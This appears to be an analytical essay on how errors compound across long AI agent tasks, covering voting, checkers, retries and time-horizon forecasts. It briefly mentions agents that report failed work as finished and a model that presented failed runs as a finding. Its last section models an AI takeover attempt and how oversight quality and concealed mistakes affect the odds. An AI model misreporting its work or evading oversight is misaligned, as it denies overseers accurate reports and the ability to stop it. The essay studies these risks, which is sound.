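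Isolating the steps generally worked better than having the model write many moves at once. But a copy of the model that is given only the current state has no evidence that an earlier move was wrong, so *r* falls to zero. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". It mattered in this puzzle because errors were not rare on every move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once there were 12 or more pieces on each side, it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. With 12 pieces on each side, one such move at least halves the chance of success, however reliable the model is on the other 167.

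One remedy is to have the model write out the next eight moves before committing to one. A bad move may lead to a contradiction later in the plan, which the model can notice and correct before making the move. The method looks ahead only when several attempts at the next move disagree, and it combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, compared with none when it handled each step in isolation.

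Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on the easy moves but more accurate on the hardest. The best amount of context is a compromise, because a model may repeat its old mistakes if it's given its whole history but can't repair them if it's given none.

### Learning to correct

Early studies raised doubts about whether models could correct themselves at all. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback often did no better and sometimes did worse. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) also reports that models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning were less accurate after a review in every case, mainly because they changed right answers to wrong ones.

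*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a simple condition for when reviewing each step helps:

error rate × share caught × share fixed > success rate × share wrongly flagged × share spoiled

An agent that gets 95% of steps right can do worse if it reviews its work. Suppose the review catches 60% of the errors and fixes half of those, which corrects 1.5 steps in every 100. If it also flags 10% of the correct steps and spoils half of those, it makes 4.75 steps wrong. The success rate per step falls to about 92%, and the chance of getting ten steps in a row right falls from 60% to 42%. Review helps only if it fixes more steps than it spoils, and this gets harder as agents improve. At 99.9% accuracy, there are 999 correct steps for every error, so a reviewer must very rarely spoil a correct step.

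Training can teach models to correct their own mistakes. The method in *Multi-Layer GRPO* has a model try to correct its own answers and rewards the attempts that end up right. After training, the model changed correct answers to wrong ones much less often. But rewarding right answers is not always enough. In *BRIAR* (2026), a small model trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method reflected successfully on only 4.9% of its critical errors in a set of competition mathematics problems. A method that gives the model more precise credit for individual steps raised this to 20.1%.

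The ability does not come from reinforcement learning alone. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors partway through models' reasoning and found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover. They sometimes pointed out the error and sometimes just continued with the right value. This need not conflict with Huang's result, because a model can react to a contradiction it meets while still working, but may have no new information when told to review a finished answer.

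### The precedent from imitation learning

Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem before language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying recordings of an expert. The expert rarely leaves the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back there. One small error takes the program into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

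Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the program makes an error with probability *ε* per step while it is in situations that the expert also meets, and in the worst case never gets back after its first error. An error on the first of *T* steps then spoils all *T* of them, an error on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected number of bad steps of about

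ε × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) ≈ εT²/2

as long as errors are rare. With *ε* at 0.1%, the program spends about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage.

This growth is quadratic rather than exponential because Ross and Bagnell count bad steps, whereas the multiplication rule gives the share of runs with no errors. In the same program, the share of error-free runs can fall exponentially, from 90% at 100 steps to 82% at 200, while the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the run's length.

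In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger. The program drives, and an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, including those caused by its own mistakes. The program then trains on these examples along with the original ones, and the cycle repeats. Because it now learns how to get back on course, the damage can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². If the program in the example recovered half the time at each step, each error would keep it off course for two steps on average, and it would spend about 0.2 steps off course in 100 and 0.4 in 200. The guarantee depends on each error doing limited damage, so it does not help much if one wrong turn takes the car off a cliff.

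Language models similarly start by learning from text that people wrote, which seldom includes the mistakes they made along the way. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier output, mistakes included, and gets a reward if it still reaches the right answer. Unlike DAgger, this method has no expert to label each step, but the model still practises in situations that its own errors create. This may help explain why the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested did not self-condition.

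Errors can compound in another way when an agent plans with a learned world model, because each prediction can magnify earlier errors. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error after *H* predictions can grow roughly in proportion to L^H/(L − 1), where *L* is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two starting states. If *L* is 1.1, an error of one millimetre per prediction can grow to more than a metre after 50 predictions. If *L* is 0.9, each step shrinks earlier errors, and the total never exceeds one centimetre. Many practical systems therefore predict only a few steps ahead.

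## Checking and voting between steps

The software around a model can correct mistakes that the model doesn't detect. It can run each step several times and keep the most common answer, or test each result and repeat the step if the test fails. The multiplication rule should then use the whole system's error rate at each step, which can be far lower than the model's own.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

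In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His simplest answer was to feed the same input to three copies of a machine and accept the result that at least two of them give.

If each copy errs with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

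3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If a model gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers would be wrong on about 0.03% of steps. Without voting, the model would get 1,000 steps in a row right about 0.004% of the time. Voting at every step would raise this to 74% with three answers, which takes three times as many model calls, and to 99% with five.

The vote has to happen at every step. If three copies each attempt all 1,000 steps and vote only at the end, the chance that at least two of them are right is about 6 in a billion, which is worse than using one copy. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If it gets a yes-or-no step right 40% of the time, a majority of three gets it right 35% of the time.

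Von Neumann's problem was harder because the device that counted the votes could fail too. No machine could be more reliable than its last component, and the general version of the three-copy design worked only if each component failed less than 0.73% of the time. The design was also impractical because every further step in a calculation tripled the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. A better design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. With bundles of 14,000 wires and components that failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could run for about eight hours between errors.

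Most of this overhead is unnecessary with language models, because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts. The problem returns when answers are free text and another model has to judge whether two of them agree. If that judge reversed the result on 0.1% of steps, the 74% above would fall to 27%.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

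Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The software kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

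1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a lead of one vote and 99², or 9,801 to 1, with a lead of two. Each extra vote of lead therefore allows a task about 99 times as long. To complete *s* steps with probability *t*, the system needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up. For a 90% chance of success, that is a lead of two for 1,000 steps, four for a million and five for a billion. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, so 1,000 steps take about 2,040 calls and a million steps about 4.1 million. The cost grows in proportion to *s* × ln(*s*), only slightly faster than the length of the task.

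GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of solving the puzzle and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and all 1,048,575 moves were right. An error-free run of that length suggests the whole system gets fewer than about one step in 350,000 wrong.

The software also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. They were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes. In the wrong replies for that move, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the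 bottom disk for the top one.

### What the puzzle left out

Every prompt contained the winning strategy, so the experiment tested whether the system could carry out a plan but not whether it could make one. The steps were also nearly all alike, because the strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve it. Each step could be judged alone, because the position of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so the software could compare votes character by character, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand.

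Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and also that a short program would solve the puzzle perfectly. Their result shows that a model with a noticeable error rate can be part of a system that completes a million dependent steps, but not that a million-step software project can be divided into steps the same way. Two good fixes for a bug rarely match word for word, and whether an edit is right may depend on a design decision made the day before.

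A small experiment on multiplication did let the system plan. The model proposed ways to split each problem and then voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some progress, though multiplication is another task where each part has one right answer.

Voting on the steps cannot fix a task that was split badly. If the instructions for a step leave out a fact it needs, every voter lacks that fact. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured how much a system loses when one agent passes its work to the next in a short note. Their task was to reconcile a ledger, with a fresh agent taking over every five transactions. A single agent avoids these losses but gets less accurate as its context fills up. From separate measurements of the two effects, they predicted that splitting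 the work would beat using a single agent on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. It did at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model and no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at about ten is untested.

### Errors that every vote shares

The calculations so far assume that votes go wrong independently. Suppose a model still errs on 1% of steps, but a tenth of its errors come from something that makes every vote wrong, such as an ambiguous instruction. All the votes are then wrong on 0.1% of steps, and no amount of voting can bring the error rate below that. Anchan and Sen write this floor as *ρε*, the shared fraction of errors times the error rate. The table shows the chance of completing 1,000 steps.

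| Votes per step | No shared errors | 1% of errors shared | 10% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 68% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 37% |

With voting, the chance of success therefore still decays exponentially, but at the rate of the shared errors. If a tenth of the errors are shared, voting can lengthen the half-life at most about tenfold. For this model to have even odds of completing a million steps, no more than about one in 14,000 of its errors could be shared.

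*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for business software that also votes on each step, assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. A new seed can prevent a random slip from recurring, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous instruction. Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by having the model answer the same 10,000 moves twice, and found no move that it got wrong both times. With an error rate near 1 in 1,000, each pass would contain only about ten errors, so this check could easily find no overlap even if a tenth of errors recurred. In the full run, which was a much better test, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence predicts, before the software discarded suspicious replies.

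When all the votes come from one model, a shared error is a step on which the model's most common answer is wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. The right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers. But one step on which a wrong answer is the most common is enough to make a long chain fail.

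Suppose a task has 1,000 steps. A model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 999 steps right but only a 40% chance on the other one, where it always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. Without voting, it completes the task 15% of the time. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises this to 31%, because it removes nearly all the errors on the easy steps. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers it to 2%, because the wrong answer almost always wins on the hard step.

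Pushkin and Abbé ran into this problem when they added the same kind of voting to their checkers puzzle. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12, the model got some moves wrong more than half the time, and voting raised its success rate only from zero to 16%. The usual mistake was to drop a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, they found no move that o4-mini got wrong more than 8% of the time, which helps explain why voting works so well there.

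Different models had trouble with largely different moves in the checkers puzzle, so a vote among several models might do better. On questions of knowledge, voting helps less than it would if models made their mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. A majority vote of 15 models with independent errors would have scored about 95%, even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

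None of these figures gives the floor for an agent's steps, and even a known correlation would not be enough, because the floor also depends on how the errors are shared. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a case in which a common factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects every model's accuracy. For models with 99% accuracy, its formula gives a floor of about 0.05% if the common factor accounts for half of the variation, and less than 0.0002% if it accounts for a quarter.

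### Checkers that miss some errors

A reliable checker can reduce errors below this floor, because it needs only one right answer among the attempts, not a majority. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect checker would have raised accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%.

Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this ideal, because they reject every invalid line. A model that gets 90% of lines right would essentially never write 10,000 correct lines in a row. If the software checks each line and has the model retry the rejected ones, the model needs about 11,100 attempts to produce 10,000 valid lines, and the last line is as trustworthy as the first. The model may still fail to find a proof, because valid lines don't always lead to one, but this wastes time rather than producing a false theorem. The remaining risk is that the formal statement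 of the theorem doesn't mean what the mathematician intended. A person has to check that statement, but not the 10,000 lines of proof.

Most work has no such checker. Programmers rely on tests, which run the code on selected inputs and can miss bugs that appear only on other inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts at the same problem, points out that this makes unit tests less comprehensive than proof checkers.

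Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and the tests catch 90% of its errors without ever rejecting correct work. About 0.1% of the accepted steps are still wrong, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is 36%. More retries do not help, because the software retries only after a rejection and these errors pass the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that any checker that accepts some wrong answers limits accuracy in this way. The limit is much lower on hard steps. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the same tests accept nine wrong answers for every ten right ones, so 47% of accepted answers are wrong.

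A model used as a checker can make the same errors as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues had models grade one another, with each grader treating its own answer as correct. Graders marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

Polling several model checkers may not help either. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested whether models could verify the steps of mathematical solutions, including some that the researchers had altered. On one measure, GPT-OSS 20B's score on the altered solutions fell from 76.3% without voting to 32.0% with a majority vote. The paper attributes this to a wrong rule of thumb that the model applies consistently, but that cannot be the full explanation if the votes were ordinary repeats of the single judgement. A majority vote is wrong only when at least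 half of the individual answers are wrong, so voting can at most double the error rate, which would have left the score at about 53%.

### Retrying a step or the whole task

How much work a checker saves depends on how often it runs. Suppose the checker makes no mistakes and adds no work, and failed work can be undone and repeated. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the checker runs after every step, a task of *n* steps takes an average of *n*/*p* steps of work. If it checks only the finished task and the agent starts again after a failure, the average is *n*/*p*ⁿ. The table gives the average number of steps an agent runs when each step has a 99% chance of success.

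| Task length | Check every step | Check every 10 steps | Check every 100 steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 101 | 111 | 273 | 273 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,010 | 1,106 | 2,732 | 23 million |
| 10,000 steps | 10,101 | 11,057 | 27,320 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |

If an agent checks its work only at the end and starts over after any error, the expected amount of work grows exponentially with the length of the task, because the chance of a run without errors shrinks exponentially. If it checks at regular intervals and redoes only the part that failed, the work grows in proportion to the task's length. Hassabis's example of 5,000 steps with a 1% error rate would take about 5,050 steps of work if the software could check each step and redo the ones that failed.

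In practice, checks take work, particularly when a person does them. If one check takes as much work as ten steps, checking every step makes the whole task take about 11 times as much work as the steps alone. Checking about every 27 steps minimizes the total, at 1.8 times. The best interval between checks gets longer as models improve and agents become more reliable.

Voting has a similar trade-off. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because two votes agree only if they match at every step. At 99% accuracy per step, giving each call 500 steps instead of one would make the whole task about 150 times as expensive.

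These averages also assume that no step is much harder than the rest. A step that succeeds 1% of the time takes 100 attempts on average, and a step beyond the model's ability never succeeds. In a batch of separate problems, the software can leave a hard one and try the others first. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested a small model on a set of school mathematics questions with a perfect checker, allowing as many attempts in total as there were problems. The model solved 33.6% of the set when it retried each problem until it succeeded, and 81.3% when it moved on after a failure. An agent on a long task can't skip a hard step if everything after it depends on the result.

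Retrying also doesn't help with actions the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. These have to be checked before the agent takes them.

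## What the model implies for forecasts of AI automation and takeover

Some forecasters use the multiplication rule to argue that AI will be slow to automate long projects, because a given agent's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. Others use it to argue that AI could automate them suddenly, because the feasible task length grows quickly as error rates fall.

### The case for slow automation

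Much of the argument concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and systems far more capable than people appear soon after. The group later called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

A 50% horizon is a generous measure of what an agent can do, because few employers would hand over a week's work to an agent that fails half the time. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With a Weibull shape of *k* = 0.6, the limit is about two minutes. Results on individual tasks show a similar gap between occasional and reliable success. METR's January suite had 19 software tasks that were estimated to take humans more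 than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

A long project also depends heavily on its hardest step. Suppose an agent has to make 100 routine decisions, each of which it gets right 99.9% of the time, and one choice of direction, which it gets right 30% of the time. The agent succeeds 27% of the time, and eliminating every routine error would raise that only to 30%.

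Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for slower progress using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam argues that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart "dramatically over-estimate the length of task an AI can accomplish" in real research. Naam converts the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons so that the same models can be compared. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. *AI 2027*'s horizons are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam's figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicts.

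This is probably the best evidence for the slow reading, but the size of the gap is doubtful. One side of each ratio is extrapolated from benchmarks, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Naam addresses the latter objection in an addendum. If 15% of the tasks in a company's data were impossible as stated, an agent would need 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. Under the half-life model, that alone would make its horizon look 3.7 times shorter. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would look 18 times shorter. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

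People don't meet a 99% standard on long tasks either. The professionals METR hired succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Companies manage human error with reviews, deadlines and second attempts, and they can do the same with agents. The comparison makes agents look a little better than they are, because they often overlook their own mistakes and report that failed work is finished.

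### What failed attempts cost

Failed attempts also cost money. The cost of a person's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the cost of a single attempt by an agent. But a longer task also takes the agent more attempts, on average 1/S(t) per success. The agent's cost per success therefore rises faster than the human cost, and at some length the person becomes cheaper.

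Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, including the time a person spends reviewing it, as a share of what a person would charge to do the task. The agent is cheaper as long as its success rate is above *c*. If computing costs 10% of the person's charge and review costs 20%, *c* is 30%. Under the half-life model, the success rate falls to 30% at about 1.7 times the 50% horizon, or 70 hours for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. With *k* = 0.6, it falls to 30% at about 100 hours.

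Even if computing were free, these limits would rise only to about 93 and 163 hours, because someone would still have to review every failed attempt. Doubling the agent's horizon would double the limits. On this argument, making models more reliable would do much more to automate long projects than making them cheaper.

The cost argument is a good reason not to give an agent a month's work and check it only at the end, but it is a weaker argument against automation in general, since a company can check the work in parts. If a person reviewed this agent's work every ten hours, about 84% of the parts would pass under the half-life model, and the whole job would cost about 36% as much as paying a human to do it, however long it was. That assumes the work divides into ten-hour parts and that a reviewer can tell whether each part is right before the next begins. Software with good tests comes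 close to meeting both conditions, but flaws in a research strategy may not appear for months. The cost argument is therefore better evidence of which work companies will automate first than that they will automate little.

### How long tasks can become feasible suddenly

The multiplication rule describes one agent at one time, so it doesn't predict how fast error rates fall from one model to the next. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the 50% horizon. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, even though each model's success rate still decays exponentially with task length.

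The table covers a project that would take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. It assumes the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the pace given in press reports on METR's November update.

| Time | 50% horizon | Success, half-life model | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months ago | 10 hours | 0.002% | 3% |
| 3.6 months ago | 20 hours | 0.4% | 9% |
| Now | 40 hours | 6% | 20% |
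| In 3.6 months | 80 hours | 25% | 35% |
| In 7.2 months | 160 hours | 50% | 50% |
| In 10.8 months | 320 hours | 71% | 63% |
| In 14.4 months | 640 hours | 84% | 74% |

Under the half-life model, success on this project rises from under 1% to 84% in 18 months. Someone who had tried it with the agents of 3.6 months ago would have seen them fail almost every time, and might have wrongly concluded that month-long projects were many years away. But the final gains in reliability are slow, and success would not reach 99% until 29 months from now, or 44 months with *k* = 0.6.

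AI agents may be able to complete very long projects without an equally long time horizon. Cotra observes that people can hardly ever split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but nearly always split a project that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan and assign the work while others carried it out, and the team could make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because team members benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. For this reason, a METR colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person.

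If Cotra is even partly right, the hazard rate per hour of human work should fall for very long projects, and a curve fitted to tasks of a few hours will underestimate success on them. By March 2026, agents had already written a browser and a C compiler. Those projects would take a person weeks or months, but they had unusually exact specifications.

### The lag behind the 50% horizon

How long does an agent's 99% horizon take to reach the length where the 50% horizon is today? If the horizons keep doubling every *D* months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the lag for a required success rate *s* is

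lag = (D / k) × log₂(ln(0.5) / ln(s)).

For 99% success, the lag is about 6.1 doublings with *k* = 1 and about 10.2 with *k* = 0.6.

| Required success rate | k = 1, doubling in 7 months | k = 1, doubling in 3.6 months | k = 0.6, doubling in 7 months | k = 0.6, doubling in 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 6 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 10 months | 2.6 years | 16 months |
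| 99% | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 5.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 99.9% | 5.5 years | 2.8 years | 9.2 years | 4.7 years |

The 3.6-year lag assumes a constant hazard rate and METR's long-run trend since 2019. (It uses METR's rounded doubling time of seven months. The unrounded 196 days gives 3.3 years.) The 1.8-year lag also assumes a constant hazard rate, but requires the much faster recent pace to continue for almost two years. The 3.1-year lag keeps the faster pace and assumes that the hazard rate falls with task length as Hamilton estimated. If the best agents now have a 40-hour horizon, they would reach 99% on week-long tasks in mid-2030 with the 3.6-year lag, September 2028 with the 1.8-year lag, and December 2029 with the 3.1-year lag.

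All three dates could be too early. If agents fail more than 1% of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, they will have no 99% horizon. The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's, and to a single attempt with no outside checks. Where checks and retries are possible, they could bring 99% reliability much sooner.

Two Claude models provide a rough test of how far the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour about a year later, in February 2026. At the 131-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026, the half-life model predicts a lag of seven months and *k* = 0.6 predicts almost 12. The observed lag is closer to the *k* = 0.6 prediction. But the two Claude models took different versions of the test, and a different choice of curve could have doubled Opus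 4.6's 80% horizon, which would shorten the lag by about four months.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

AI progress in 2025 fell short of the fastest forecasts. A commenter in tdo's LessWrong thread noted that the steeper of *AI 2027*'s curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes in August. The commenter thought it unlikely that anyone would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon within months, and nobody did. The following February, Opus 4.6's horizon was still only about one hour. Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was about 75%.

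The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a similar disappointment. There had been reasonable arguments that larger training runs would bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

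By early 2026, forecasts based on the trend were underestimating progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a few more in case the recent speed-up was real. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours.

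The best agents in Kinniment and colleagues' November update can finish tasks that take people about a working week. That is well above Cotra's January median and, so far, well below the March guess. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the new suite contains more open-ended work. The record doesn't favour either camp much. Forecasters who expected a sudden jump in 2025 were wrong about the date, and an experienced forecaster who allowed for some acceleration still underestimated progress in 2026. None of these forecasting errors is evidence about the shape of the decay curve, because a change in the doubling time would have moved the horizons in the same way under any shape.

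It is also unclear how long the faster pace will last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct answers during training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### Judgement and real work

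In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested that agents struggled more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with the skills needed for single steps, as one would expect from the multiplication rule. By late 2026, much of the evidence suggested that certain single steps were the harder problem.

In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks, though the tasks were not hard enough to show its limits.

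METR found the same split in its November update, with a much longer horizon on checkable tasks but no useful designs for new AI evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

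In October, Epoch AI tested agents on 11 tasks from its own work, using six models. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against the standards for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. It stresses that this is "still a failed task", because a manager would have sent back every one of these pieces of work.

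In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Each later step may have followed sensibly from the last, but the conclusion was worthless. Fewer random slips would not have prevented this, and neither would a vote among copies of the model if they all interpreted the results the same way.

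The multiplication rule suggests that scores like 65% can give way to usable work fairly abruptly. If a task has 20 requirements of equal difficulty and a model meets each independently, a 65% rate per requirement gives a fully acceptable result about once in 5,500 attempts. A 95% rate gives one in 36% of attempts, and a 99% rate in 82%. Real requirements vary in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models have been meeting the easier ones, in which case the remaining gains will take longer. But models can already do basic chart-making well enough to be useful. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

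Newer models did not change the overall result in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard for employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost an artificial general intelligence, but agrees that it falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, and says these gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". If so, the strongest argument for slow automation is now that agents get some hard steps wrong nearly every time, and the accumulation of small errors is a much weaker one.

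Agents can speed up AI research without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that they already speed it up. It estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without needing people.

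Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a speed-up is compatible with the short internal horizons that Naam reports, because research can go faster even if people choose the direction, give agents many short tasks and discard the failures. Faster research could in turn make error rates fall faster. A forecaster who assumes a fixed doubling time because agents can't yet finish long projects alone may therefore be too cautious.

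### Whether a takeover attempt is a chain of fatal steps

An AI system that tried to take control against people's wishes would presumably need a long plan, and discovery might end it at any stage. The multiplication rule therefore suggests that the attempt would be unlikely to succeed. If each step carried a 1% risk of being discovered and stopped, a 1,000-step plan would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of success.

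A mistake ends a takeover attempt only if someone notices it and acts in time. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and overseers catch half of these mistakes before the system can repair or conceal them. It then completes 1,000 steps without being stopped 0.7% of the time. If overseers catch only one mistake in twenty, that rises to 61%. A takeover attempt therefore resembles a chain of unrecoverable steps only where oversight is good, and the quality of monitoring can matter as much as the reliability of the AI.

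Time horizons from ordinary tasks are a poor guide to these odds. METR's tasks have no opponent, whereas people would try to stop a takeover once they recognised it. But much of a takeover plan might be ordinary work that raises no suspicion. A system could also wait for a good opportunity, which few benchmarks allow. While it waited, though, its developers might replace it or improve their monitoring.

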